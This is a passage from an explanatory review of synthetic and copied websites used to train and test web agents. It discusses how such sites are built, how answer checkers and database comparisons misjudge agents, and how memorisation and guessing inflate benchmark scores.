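In VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues give a coding agent screenshots of a real site and tell it to write a detailed description of the site, then build a copy that looks and functions the same. The agent has to write the pages, the server, a database filled with realistic data and the Python library that later computes the answers. It also writes one script to start the site and another to restore the database to its original state.

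The agent then opens its own site in a browser, tries the functions and compares the pages with the screenshots. For each fault, it writes a bug report with the steps to reproduce it, the expected and actual results, and a picture. It fixes the faults and tests the site again. On one retail site, it found missing sections on the homepage, incomplete text on information pages and differences between the desktop and mobile layouts. This process is good at finding things that look wrong or don't work, but it could easily miss an incorrect price that looks plausible in a screenshot.

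Building a site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, including debugging and writing the tasks. Chae and colleagues report 149 sites, but their analysis of failures starts from 136 candidates. The system failed to build 39, which left 97 for training. If the average cost includes failed attempts, each usable site cost about $5. Common problems included missing start scripts and failed task generation. Some sites ran but had other faults, often because more than 100 sites shared a single server and competed for the same network ports. Running each site in its own container would avoid this.

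Four graduate students with a computer science background tested a sample of the sites. Navigation and forms worked every time, but filters worked in 88% of cases and search in 81%. These failures matter because information questions depend heavily on search and filters. The students rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5 on average.

The sites' content is less convincing than their appearance. In the copy of Discogs, a music database, the top trending release is "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network" by the Chavez Trio. In the copy of the gaming site IGN, the first deal is called "Outside goal official defense". The copy of the recipe site Epicurious lists a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake as Korean. Much of this looks like the output of a random text generator. The answer keys can still be exact, and no agent could know these answers from training. But an agent on a real site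 can often tell from an odd result that it has opened the wrong page, which is harder here because odd results are normal.

### MyPCBench: seventeen sites about one person

Many everyday questions involve several sites. To find out what a trip cost, someone might look through their email, bank account and airline bookings. For *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to build 17 linked copies of consumer services, including Gmail, Airbnb, Uber and Chase Bank. All the accounts belong to one user, Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*. The sites' databases have 226 tables and roughly 42,000 rows, including 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails.

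Like RIKER's documents, the sites must share the same facts, so Jang and colleagues generate all the databases from a single JSON document about Michael. It covers his contacts, finances, routines, trips and other events. One event is a dinner at Cooper's Seafood House at 7:30pm on 28 March 2026. One program reads this entry and writes the restaurant reservation and the bank charge. Other programs add the event to the calendar, put searches such as "romantic restaurants scranton" in the browser history, and write a chat message asking Michael's colleague Jim what to wear. The date and place agree across the sites because they come from the same entry.

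The sites must also still agree after the agent acts. If it orders food, the bank account shows a new charge and a confirmation arrives by email. Separate copies of the services could not do this without extra code to connect them.

The programs make random choices, but they produce the same files every time if the tester fixes the reference date, because the random seed depends only on the persona's name and the program's identifier. Before each task, the tester restores a saved snapshot of the whole computer, so the stored answers stay correct, which is not true after some of VeriEnv's resets.

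Jang and colleagues deliberately put some contradictions in MyPCBench to find out whether an agent reads all the relevant sources or stops at the first. This is a fair test because the researchers know where the contradictions are and can account for them when they define success. An accidental contradiction looks the same to the agent, but the tester doesn't know to account for it.

At least two of the MyPCBench researchers reviewed each of the 184 tasks, ran it from start to finish and confirmed that the answer could be found on the computer. They use a model judge to grade the agents, even on simple lookups such as the number of airline miles in an account, so the benchmark does not rely on computed answers, though it has the records to produce them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the six models tested, fully completing 66% of the tasks that used one application and 36% of those that used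 seven or more. Tasks with more applications are usually longer too, so the difference does not show how much of the difficulty comes from combining information across sites.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: writing each page on request

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, presents models trained to act as the environment. Each model receives a description of the starting situation, everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action, then writes what the agent sees next. It can imitate seven kinds of environment, including websites, phones and command lines.

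The Qwen team used this to create fictional worlds for search agents. An agent in one of these worlds can send a query and get a list of results with short snippets, or ask for the full text of a page. It does not see a page layout or click buttons.

The team built 1,000 such worlds, each around its own database. The system first collects real documents about a subject, then designs database tables for a fictional version of it. A language model fills the tables with 300 to 500 rows in total. The system then runs SQL queries to get exact answers and turns the queries into questions in ordinary language. One world, for example, has a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but fictional model numbers. Other worlds are built around obscure details or simulated private information.

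Fixed rules and a language model both check that the facts are realistic, for example that prices are in a sensible range. Automated searches help ensure that the facts can't be found on the real web. An agent therefore can't have learned the answers in training and has to use the simulated search engine. The Qwen team also used fiction because, if the model invented search results about the real world, an agent trained on them might later treat the inventions as true.

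The simulator has instructions to answer searches with snippets that "tease information without fully answering". Each page of results mixes highly relevant, moderately relevant and background items. The agent has to open full pages, try different queries and combine what it finds to answer the question. The simulated search engine is deliberately less helpful than a real one, whose snippets often contain enough information. Agents trained in these worlds still improved on real search tasks.

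### Why model-written pages can contradict the records

In Qwen-AgentWorld, the SQL answer is exact, but a language model writes the pages anew each time. The model will usually copy a number such as the rent of Dock 7 correctly from the record, but this isn't guaranteed, as it would be if code printed the number.

The model also has to invent whatever the database lacks. If an agent asks for the address of Foss's office and the database has no address field, the model may give different addresses in different runs. This is harmless unless the question depends on the address.

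Leaving something out can be just as serious. Suppose an agent searches for two-bedroom flats in North that allow pets, and the model lists Quay 4 but omits Dock 7. Quay 4 is then the cheapest suitable flat the agent can see, so the agent answers "Vale". The correct answer according to the database is "Foss", so the agent fails even though it read the pages correctly. The instruction to withhold information makes such mistakes harder to detect, because some omissions are intentional. By the earlier definition, the answer is recoverable only if the simulator eventually reveals every record that matters.

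The Qwen team's own benchmark suggests that search is particularly hard to simulate. It compares a model's output with what real environments returned, and the best scores were 37.8 for search, 68.5 for software engineering and 70.1 for calls to software tools. Part of the reason is that real web content keeps changing, which isn't a problem in a fictional world. But the team also found that models had trouble keeping facts consistent over a long series of searches, which could affect fictional worlds too. The scores don't measure how often a page contradicts the database.

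To reduce the problem, the Qwen team gives the simulator precise instructions and a detailed starting state. They found that its output became less faithful without enough of this detail. For a world set in 2030, the starting state might include the fact that 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator then has to write population records and news articles that fit. This makes contradictions less likely but can't rule them out. The facts are checked before the simulator writes any pages, so those checks can't catch contradictions in the pages themselves. A tester could add a later check that compares the names and numbers on each page with the database before the agent sees them.

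### Combining code and model-written text

Several projects give the model less freedom. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, for example, uses ordinary code for navigation, scrolling, menus and typing. It calls on a model only for certain events, such as submitting an order, and the model can only propose a change to the database. The system accepts the change if it fits the database's structure and the site's rules. This check would stop a booking for a flat that does not exist, but it might miss a booking for the right flat in the wrong month.

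*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) keeps the model as the environment but gives it tools for looking up the stored state. The model is instructed to read the state before deciding what has changed, and not to invent unsupported values. When the real environment would show something the model cannot determine, the model writes something plausible and records the uncertainty. A tester could use these records to discard questions that depend on invented details.

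In *Web World Models* (2025), ordinary web code holds the facts and rules, and a language model writes descriptions and stories on top of them. On the flat-letting site, code would print the rent and the number of bedrooms, and a model would write a paragraph about the neighbourhood. That paragraph could still contradict the database, for example by describing Mill 9, which does not allow pets, as ideal for dog owners. The tester would have to keep the model from mentioning any field that a question uses, or check the text afterwards.

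### Comparing the approaches

| | Built from a specification | Copied from a real site | Written on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the records | Code copies the values, but may sort or filter wrongly | The same, and a careless reset can change the data | The model may miscopy, omit or invent facts |
| Variety | Any type of site a model can specify | Sites for which screenshots are available | Almost any subject, without new code |
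| Cost | About $1.93 (InfiniteWeb) to $3.80 (AutoWebWorld) per site | About $3.60 per site (VeriEnv) | No site to build, but a model has to write every page |
| Resemblance to real sites | Realistic design, often with little data | Closest in appearance, but the content may be nonsense | Realistic text, but no page layout in the search worlds |

The costs per site are not strictly comparable. VeriEnv's figure includes writing the tasks, for example, and AutoWebWorld's does not. But all are low enough that human checking is likely to be the larger expense. Running costs differ more. If 1,000 agents each view 20 pages, a coded site can serve all 20,000 at almost no cost, while a simulator has to write each one. The main advantages of the Qwen team's simulator are that it can imitate systems that would be hard to build or unsafe to use, and that a tester can change its behaviour with a written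 instruction. The team does not present it as a way to save money.

Errors in code are also easier to find and fix. If a filter leaves out Dock 7, it will do so every time, and the tester can fix it for all future runs. A language model might leave out Dock 7 in one run and include it in the next, so the tester would have to check every run to know which failures were the agent's fault.

For questions with exact answers, it therefore makes sense for code to display every fact that a query uses. Language models can still design the site, write the code, invent the records and add descriptive text. A program can then check the site by opening every page and comparing the displayed values with the database. It should also try each filter and sort order and compare the results with those of an independent query. These checks would catch a list sorted in the wrong direction, which AutoWebWorld's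 replay could miss, and a page that prints the wrong field, which InfiniteWeb's tests could miss.

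## How is the agent's reply checked, and how often is the check wrong?

On the flat-letting site, one question asks who lets the cheapest two-bedroom flat in North that allows pets, and the answer key is "Foss". One web agent may reply "Foss", another "FOSS." and a third "The flat is Dock 7, and Foss lets it." All three are right, but only the first is identical to the key. The checker needs a rule that passes all three and still fails a wrong answer such as "Vale".

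### Matching a reply with the key

Most checkers begin by normalising both texts, or removing differences that don't affect the meaning. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark with three simulated websites that each come in six designs, has unusually thorough rules for this. Its checkers convert accents and curly quotation marks to plain characters, ignore capitals and extra spaces, and strip formatting marks and outer punctuation. An exact-match rule then requires the two texts to be identical. "FOSS." becomes "foss" and passes, but the full sentence about Dock 7 still fails.

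A required-phrase rule, often called must_include, passes any reply that contains the key, so it accepts the full sentence. But it also accepts "Either Vale or Foss" and "Anyone but Foss". TimeWarp can add a must_exclude rule for phrases that a correct reply would not contain. TimeWarp also matches only whole words, so a key of "10" does not match "100".

*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for browsers and other software, counts 176 WebArena tasks that check the reply for required phrases and only 45 that use exact match. Checking for required phrases can also leave part of a question unchecked. The Columbus question asks for a name and a price, but the sample checker that Chae and colleagues print requires only the name, so an agent that gives the right name and the wrong price would pass.

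Numbers need a separate rule, because "1,120" and "1120.00" are the same rent. TimeWarp's rule handles formatted figures, expressions such as "57.7 million" and words such as "thirteen". It requires the exact number unless the task allows a tolerance, which is useful when an agent may round. For example, the average of the four rents per bedroom in North is 643.75, so the task should allow enough tolerance to accept "644".

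If the tolerance is too large, the checker will accept wrong answers. If the key is Dock 7's rent of 1120 and the tolerance is 10%, the checker will also accept 1180, the rent of Quay 4. The tolerance should be smaller than the gap between the key and any answer that a likely mistake would produce. For a count, it should normally be zero.

Some questions have a list as their answer. For example, the flats in North that allow pets are Quay 4, Dock 7 and Kiln 5. Checking for these names as three required phrases would detect a missing flat but not an extra one, so an agent that listed every flat in North would pass. A set comparison requires exactly these three names, in any order. If the question asks for the flats from cheapest to most expensive, the checker must also compare the order.

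TimeWarp checks 229 of its 231 tasks with combinations of these rules. A model judge checks the other two, which call for a subjective comparison. A language model drafted each rule, along with three correct replies in different wording and three plausible wrong ones. A second model then looked for wrong replies the rule would accept and correct replies it would reject. The researchers reviewed the cases the models flagged.

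The finished rules agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs the team had collected from GPT-5. Carefully tested rules can therefore handle replies in ordinary language. The agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts were correct, because a wrong reference answer would cause errors in both the rules' and the judge's verdicts.

### Word overlap and WebFactory's threshold

A more lenient method counts the words that the reply and the key have in common. Precision is the share of the reply's words that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that appear in the reply. F1 combines the two:

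F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If c is the number of matching words, this simplifies to:

F1 = 2c / (words in the reply + words in the key)

When Fan and colleagues train an agent in WebFactory, they normalise its final answer and each answer on a list of equivalents, then compare them. They accept the final answer if its F1 score against any answer on the list is at least 0.5. The score is 1 if all the words match and 0 if none do.

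This rule can accept a wrong answer. Suppose a question asks for a café's weekend hours and the key is "9 am to 5 pm". The reply "9 am to 6 pm" has five words, like the key, and four of them match. Its F1 is 0.8, so it passes with the wrong closing time.

The same rule can reject a correct answer. "The café is open from 9 am until 5 pm on Saturdays and Sundays" has 14 words, of which four match the key. Its F1 is 8/19, or about 0.42, so it fails. A longer list of equivalent answers might solve this problem but not the first one.

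The check is most likely to accept a wrong answer when only a small part of the key distinguishes it from other answers. "Vale" scores 0 against "Foss" because they have no words in common. But if the site also had a flat called Dock 9, "Dock 9" would score exactly 0.5 against "Dock 7" and pass, because both contain "Dock".

Fan and colleagues say that F1 scoring makes training more stable. However, the threshold turns the score into a pass or fail, so a half-right answer earns the same reward as a perfect one. A tester could stay lenient about wording but require the reply to include every number and name in the answer key.

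### Checking what an agent changed

For an action task, the checker can look at the site's records and ignore the wording of the reply. If a visitor wants to view the flat Dock 7 at 10:00 on 5 May, the simplest checker looks for a booking with that flat, date and time. It would pass an agent that booked the viewing twice, or one that also cancelled the visitor's viewing of another flat. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports this weakness in its own checkers, which confirm that the requested state exists but not that everything else stayed the same.

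A stricter checker saves a copy of the database before the run, compares it with the database afterwards and lists every difference. For an agent that made both mistakes, the comparison would show:

| Change | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Viewings of Dock 7 added for 5 May at 10:00 | 1 | 2 |
| Viewings of Rope 3 deleted | 0 | 1 |
| Other records added, deleted or updated | 0 | 0 |

*Agent-Diff* (2026) uses this method for tasks in business software. Each requirement specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. If the agent makes any other change, it fails the task and gets no credit for the parts it did correctly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which has 507 business tasks, compares the final database with a prepared correct version. The comparison also reveals duplicates and changes to unrelated records.

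Such checks can be too strict. Many sites record harmless changes on every visit, such as a higher page-view count, and the tester has to exempt these. A task may also have several acceptable results. If the visitor would accept any morning that week, a check that sets conditions on the fields can allow for this, but a comparison with a single prepared database can't.

Comparing the database before and after the task also misses anything the agent did and then undid. For example, it might book a viewing of the wrong flat and cancel it a minute later, after the letting agent has received a notification. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a test should check whether the user authorised every change along the way. To do this, the tester needs a log of changes as well as the two copies of the database.

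The comparison program may have faults. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) deliberately damaged each type of database before the experiment and made sure its program detected the damage.

The same comparison can also help with information questions, where the list of changes should normally be empty. If an agent correctly answers "Foss" but also sends Foss an enquiry, it has done something the visitor did not ask for, and checking only the reply would miss this.

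TimeWarp's shop has a simpler way to check a purchase. After an order, the site displays a confirmation code computed from the product and the chosen option, and the agent has to report the code. The checker can then grade the purchase like an information question, without looking at the database, but it won't detect a second, unwanted order.

### Why REAL uses a model judge for information questions

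A benchmark can have exact data and still use a model to grade replies. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, presents replicas of 11 popular sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and LinkedIn, with 112 tasks. The replicas are deterministic, meaning the same actions always produce the same results. Prices, availability, messages, dates and times are fixed.

Each replica keeps its state in the browser's local storage. For an action task, a program compares the storage before and after the run, and every required change must match exactly. For an information question, a language model grades the reply against a rubric, a written list of what a correct answer must contain. Some tasks, such as buying an item and reporting the final cost, combine the two, and the agent must pass both checks.

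Because the data never change, Garg and colleagues could have computed exact keys for many of the information questions. But when replies vary in format and wording, a rubric is easier to write than a key that covers every correct wording. REAL is open to all kinds of agents, including commercial ones whose reply format a tester may not control. Some questions ask for several facts at once, such as how many events are in different calendars. Some tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that does not exist, and the agent has to explain this in its own words.

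With a model as the judge, the verdict is no longer deterministic. The same reply might get a different grade if the company behind the model updates it. The risk is smaller than with the judges used on live websites, discussed earlier, because REAL's judge only has to compare a short reply with known facts, while those judges had to infer from screenshots whether a task had succeeded. Still, TimeWarp's results suggest that ordinary rules could handle most questions of this kind if a tester put enough work into writing them.

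The Surfer 2 team also used judges when they tested their agent on WebArena, replacing the benchmark's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. They wanted to accept correct answers that were worded differently and reject wrong answers that contained a matching phrase. They also had to correct faulty labels in 71 tasks, almost 9% of the benchmark, because a wrong label leads to wrong verdicts under either method.

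### How an exact computation gives a wrong verdict

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same reply and data, but that verdict may be wrong every time. Five common faults can make it fail an agent that did nothing wrong:

| Fault | Example on the flat-letting site | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The page and the data disagree | Dock 7 costs 1120 in the records but 1220 on the page | Chooses Quay 4 at 1180 and replies "Vale" |
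| A reset changes the data | The site now has different flats, but the key is still "Foss" | Names the letting agent of the new cheapest flat |
| The question has two readings | The key for average rent per bedroom is 644 | Divides total rent by total bedrooms and replies "607" |
| A feature is broken | The pet filter returns no results | Replies that no flat allows pets |
| The rule rejects a paraphrase | The key for the closing time is "16:30" | Replies "half past four in the afternoon" |

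Question design can prevent the double reading, as discussed earlier. The other faults can occur even when the question is clear and its answer can be worked out from correctly built pages.

The opposite error, passing an agent that failed, can happen when a site still contains changes from earlier runs. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six false successes of this kind in its web-agent experiments. Counting them as failures changed one of its findings.

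*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring fault in a benchmark for AI agents. To work out the correct final state, the scoring program reset the database and carried out a reference solution, but it did not restore the agent's version afterwards. This did not affect the benchmark's own score, because the program had already recorded the agent's result. But a separate program that scored the run later would check the database left by the reference solution and credit the agent with it. The researchers demonstrated this with an agent that passed even though it made no changes and only said goodbye.

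### VeriEnv's human audit

The four graduate students who tested VeriEnv's sites also checked its tasks and the programs that grade them. Two of them rated 15 instances and the other two rated a different 15, so each instance had two ratings. They judged whether an agent could carry out the task on the site as described, and whether the grading program correctly determined if the task was complete.

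Annotators judged 90% of the tasks executable and 76% of the checkers correct. Their mean agreement on these yes-or-no judgments was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, slightly higher than the 0.53 to 0.57 that Rosset and colleagues found for runs on live websites. The most common cause of checker errors was the reset problem described earlier. The resets did not preserve the random seed, the starting value that determines which random data a program generates.

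Thirty instances are a small sample of 7,400 tasks. If the researchers chose them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the checker's error rate runs from about 12% to 42%.

To see what such errors do to a score, let s be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, r the share of successful runs that the checker rejects, and a the share of failed runs that it accepts. The measured score is:

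m = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

A perfect agent has s = 1, so its measured score is 1 − r. If VeriEnv's 24% error rate applies to successful runs, that score is 76%. The 10% of tasks that are not executable could lower it to as little as 66%, if none of them also have faulty checkers. If all of them do, the score stays at 76%.

The errors also make agents look more similar than they are. Suppose r is 0.24, a is zero, and two agents really complete 60% and 50% of the tasks. Their measured scores will be 45.6% and 38%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.6. Setting a to zero is reasonable if outdated keys cause most of the errors, because an agent is unlikely to give an outdated answer by chance. Repeating the test on the same data would not help, since the same keys would reject the same correct replies.

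When the checker rejects a correct run, the harm to training depends on the method. Chae and colleagues train their agents only on runs that pass, so they mainly lose a useful example. A method that also penalises failed runs would train the agent to avoid correct behaviour.

### How often hand-written checkers are wrong

Checkers that people write for individual tasks can be just as unreliable. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 of the WebArena tasks, with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on how to do similar tasks. People then reviewed the runs that the checker had marked as failures, and changed a verdict only if there was clear evidence that the agent had met the request.

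Across the four set-ups, the checker rejected 47 successful runs. Correcting these errors raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The checker rejected between 16% and 25% of all successful runs, close to the 24% error rate in VeriEnv. Common causes were strict formatting rules, site changes that the final check missed, and agents that got the right result but then stopped or answered in a way the checker did not recognise.

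The errors also affected comparisons. Without the guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43. The corrected figures were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from the checker's errors.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models labelled every run. People then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. The benchmarks' verdicts were wrong for 15.3% of the runs. The agent had succeeded in 10.7%, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it.

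For WebArena, 5 of the 23 failure verdicts (22%) were wrong. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, out of the top ten posts in a books forum, but the checker rejected its answer. Gan and colleagues' corrections amount to 8% to 11% of recorded failures. Theirs is probably the better estimate for WebArena because it comes from far more runs, though the agents were different.

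Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, whose checkers inspect the records of a business application. This fits the idea that checking records is more reliable than matching text, but 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, checkers that also inspect the final state wrongly rejected 8 of 57 runs, often because the agent had found a valid solution that the checker did not allow for.

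Both audits reviewed only runs that the checkers had marked as failures, so they can't show how often the checkers pass an agent that didn't complete the task. The corrected scores may therefore still be too high.

### Repairing keys and pages

Rerunning the query after each reset fixes an outdated key, and Chae and colleagues found that this reliably corrected the errors from lost seeds. Restoring a saved snapshot, as MyPCBench does, avoids the problem. But neither helps if the query is wrong or the page shows the wrong value.

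To find those faults, the tester has to use the site as a visitor would. A script can open a browser, follow the intended route, read the answer from the page and compare it with the key. If the two answers differ, the page, the key or the script has a fault.

Fan and colleagues apply a related check to the runs they collect for training. They have a strong agent carry out each task, then replay its actions to check that they lead to the same state. They also check that the run includes the important steps and, for an information question, that the answer matches the answer key. This removes many bad examples, but it can hide an error in the key, because correct runs that would have exposed the error are discarded. Before discarding the runs, a tester could look for questions on which several runs give the same answer but the key has a different one.

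*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* describes checks for finding faults before any agent uses a site. Ordinary code performs the first set, which *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* calls symbolic checks. They confirm that:

- a visitor can reach every page from the home page
- every link leads to a page that exists
- the records have valid types and values, with no required fields missing
- every value on a page comes from a field that exists in the database
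- every control that changes data refers to existing fields and accepts valid input

On 500 generated sites, only 48.6% of tasks were feasible at first, meaning that some reasonably short series of actions would complete them. Rule-based checks alone raised this to 53.2%. The full system added four checkers based on GPT-4, which looked for missing page elements, implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that no visitor could finish. The system then repaired the faults and rechecked the affected parts. The share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%, and people's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

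The symbolic checks add so little alone because they test whether the parts of a site exist and fit together, not whether they do what a task requires. If a page shows a flat's deposit where its rent should be, every field exists and the check passes. It can also pass when a link leads to a real page that lacks the button an agent needs. The checker that looks for tasks that cannot be completed was especially important, and without it the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6%. A feasible task can still have the wrong answer key, so these figures do not measure how often the verdicts would be right.

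### WebArena Verified

Correcting a benchmark that is already in use may require reviewing every task, as Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues did for WebArena. *WebArena Verified* reports their audit of all 812 tasks, in which they clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and replaced substring matching with rules for each type of data. For tasks that change a site, the new checks also verify the site's underlying state.

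Agents now have to reply in a fixed JSON format that states whether they looked something up, changed something or navigated to a page, whether they succeeded, and what data they found. The online guide to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for monthly order counts. The agent lists 12 orders for "Jan", 7 for "Feb" and 5 for "March". The checker converts the abbreviations to full month names before comparing each month and count with the answer key, so it accepts the inconsistent abbreviations but would reject a wrong count.

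The new format also prevents some false passes. When the task was to retrieve data from a page, the original checker could pass an agent that opened the right page but never reported the data. The new version also checks whether the agent says it was retrieving data.

The evaluation now also uses a recording of the requests between the browser and the site, so researchers can correct a checker and rescore old runs without starting the websites again. ServiceNow has repaired several known faults in the sites themselves.

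Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues tested only one baseline agent. The new version reduced its false negatives, the successes that a checker marks as failures, by about 11%. The figure doesn't cover false passes, and other agents may benefit more or less. The JSON format also creates a new kind of failure, in which an agent finds the right answer but formats it incorrectly. ServiceNow expects this to be rare with modern models.

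The tasks still need maintenance after an audit. *Web$hell* (2026) uses only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could not be downloaded. The recommended subset of hard tasks has also grown from 137 to 258, so scores on it are comparable only if they come from the same version.

Testers can find many faults without a full human audit. They can give every checker some runs with known outcomes, much as TimeWarp did with correct and nearly correct replies. For the Dock 7 question, "Foss lets it" should pass, while "Vale" and an empty reply should fail. For the viewing, one correct booking should pass, while a double booking and an agent that does nothing should fail. If a checker gets any of these wrong, the tester can fix it before the real test.

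## Can an agent get the answer without browsing for it?

Even a perfect checker establishes only that the reply is right, not how the agent got it. On the flat-letting site, an agent that replies "Foss" gets full marks if it filtered the flats, compared the rents and opened the page for Dock 7. It also gets full marks if it remembered the answer, guessed it, or read it in a file that the site sent to the browser.

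### Remembering the answer

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of asking a language model for Mozart's date of birth. The date appears many times in the model's training data, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model looked it up, worked it out or recalled it.

A copy of a real website has the same weakness if it keeps the real content. On a copy of a music database, an agent could name the band behind a famous album without opening a page. The risk is greatest for well-known facts that rarely change, and small for things like one customer's order history. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that builds test websites without human help. To make the sites realistic, the system collects product information, news text and images from real ones such as Amazon and Booking.com, so a model may already know some of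 what the pages contain.

Fictional data avoid the problem only if they were invented for the test. MyPCBench's user is Michael Scott, so a model trained on text about *The Office* could say where he works without opening a site. Even data invented for a test may end up in the next model's training data once they are published. This may be why some older question sets have become easier. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that each combine several facts, was meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Without that text, Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26% on F1, the measure of word overlap described earlier.

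In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured how much memory contributes to a model's score. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two sets of more than 6,000 linked documents. One set uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and links are otherwise the same, so any difference in scores should come from what a model knows about the real names.

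Six models answered 1,200 questions with no access to the documents. The models scored about 20 out of 100 on F1 when the questions used real names and almost 0 when the names were invented. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well have memorized more.

Memory also helped the models navigate. In a second task, a model started on one page and had up to 30 steps to reach another by following links. When it could see only the links, its success rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names. One model trying to reach the page for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to Belgian geography, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Letting the models read the full pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

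So memory can raise an agent's score even when it doesn't contain the answer, because it can help the agent find the answer. The effect may be smaller on sites where agents find answers mainly through search boxes, filters or sort buttons, which SynthWorlds doesn't have.

PhantomWiki avoids stale data by generating a new fictional world for every evaluation. A program creates a population with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies, then writes a short article about each person from templates. Another program works out every correct answer to questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The model receives only the articles. Generating a world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes on eight processor cores.

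The program is extremely unlikely to generate the same world twice. Among 50 people there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible friendships, and each one either exists or doesn't, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible networks even before the program assigns jobs. A model could still learn the templates and the usual types of question from earlier worlds, which might raise its score a little. Gong and colleagues left it to future work to test how well their method resists memorisation.

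### Could invented facts test something else?

Fictional data may contradict what a model learned in training. Suppose a simulated film site credits a famous film to the wrong director. An agent that reads the page correctly might still give the real director's name, or decide that the page is mistaken. The question then tests whether the agent answers from the page rather than from memory, which matters on the real web too but is a different skill from finding the page.

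Changing facts about real people and things also tends to create contradictions. Gong and colleagues point out that if Mozart's article were changed to say he was born in 2025, someone would also have to edit Beethoven's article, which says the two might have met in 1787.

Invented names avoid most of this conflict, because a model has no beliefs about Caleb Ardent to contradict. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving models ten documents per question, including all the ones they needed. The models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory of the real names sometimes distracted the models from the text. A fictional world that keeps some real names, such as the smartphone market with real brands in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, is more likely to conflict with what a model remembers.

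A fictional site takes away background knowledge that helps people browse the real web, such as knowing that Ghent is in Belgium. An agent that fails there may be bad at browsing, or may only lack knowledge that it would normally have. Gu and colleagues raise this objection to all tests that use only invented data.

The search tool in these experiments, which itself relied on a language model, also found the right documents less often when names were invented. When the models could search only once before answering, the advantage of real names grew by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they could alternate between searching and reasoning, the advantage shrank by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

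A score on fictional data therefore probably understates how well an agent would do on familiar subjects. For a test of browsing skill, this seems a smaller problem than crediting the agent with finding facts it already knew. A tester with enough resources could run the same questions under both real and invented names, as SynthWorlds does, and report both scores.

### Guessing

The flat-letting site has only three letting agents, so an agent that picks one at random will be right a third of the time. To see what this does to a score, let p be the share of questions that the agent really answers by browsing. It guesses on the remaining 1 − p and gets a third of those right, so the observed score is:

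s = p + (1 − p)/3

If an agent finds a share p of the answers and guesses the rest with a one-in-three chance of being right, a score of 60% means 0.6 = p + (1 − p)/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1.8 = 3p + 1 − p, so 2p = 0.8 and p = 0.4. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have found only 40% of the answers.

With any other chance g of guessing correctly, the same steps give:

p = (s − g)/(1 − g)

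| What the question asks for | Chance of a correct guess | Share really found if the score is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | 20% |
| One of three letting agents | 1/3 | 40% |
| The letting agents of two unrelated flats | 1/9 | 55% |
| One of 300 jobs | 1/300 | 59.9% |

The easiest remedy for guessing is to ask for a value that few records share. PhantomWiki draws each person's job from more than 300 options and their hobby from more than 600, so blind guesses almost never succeed. On the flat-letting site, the tester could ask for the rent of the cheapest suitable flat instead of the name of its letting agent.

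Asking for several values also makes guessing harder, as long as one value doesn't reveal the others. "Which flat is it, and who lets it?" is hardly safer than asking for the flat alone, because an agent that guesses the flat can read the letting agent's name on its page. Asking who lets the cheapest flat in North and who lets the cheapest in South requires two separate guesses. It also requires two successful searches, so even agents that don't guess will score lower.

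An agent can often guess better than at random. Reed lets three of the six flats, so if a question asks who lets a randomly chosen flat, always answering "Reed" is right half the time. An agent that found only 20% of the answers and guessed the rest this way would score about 60%. Model-written data often repeats values, which makes the problem worse. On AutoWebWorld's health portal, five of the 20 doctors are rated 4.9, so an agent asked for a doctor's rating could always answer "4.9" and be right a quarter of the time. A generator can reduce the problem by choosing questions so that each possible answer is correct about equally often.

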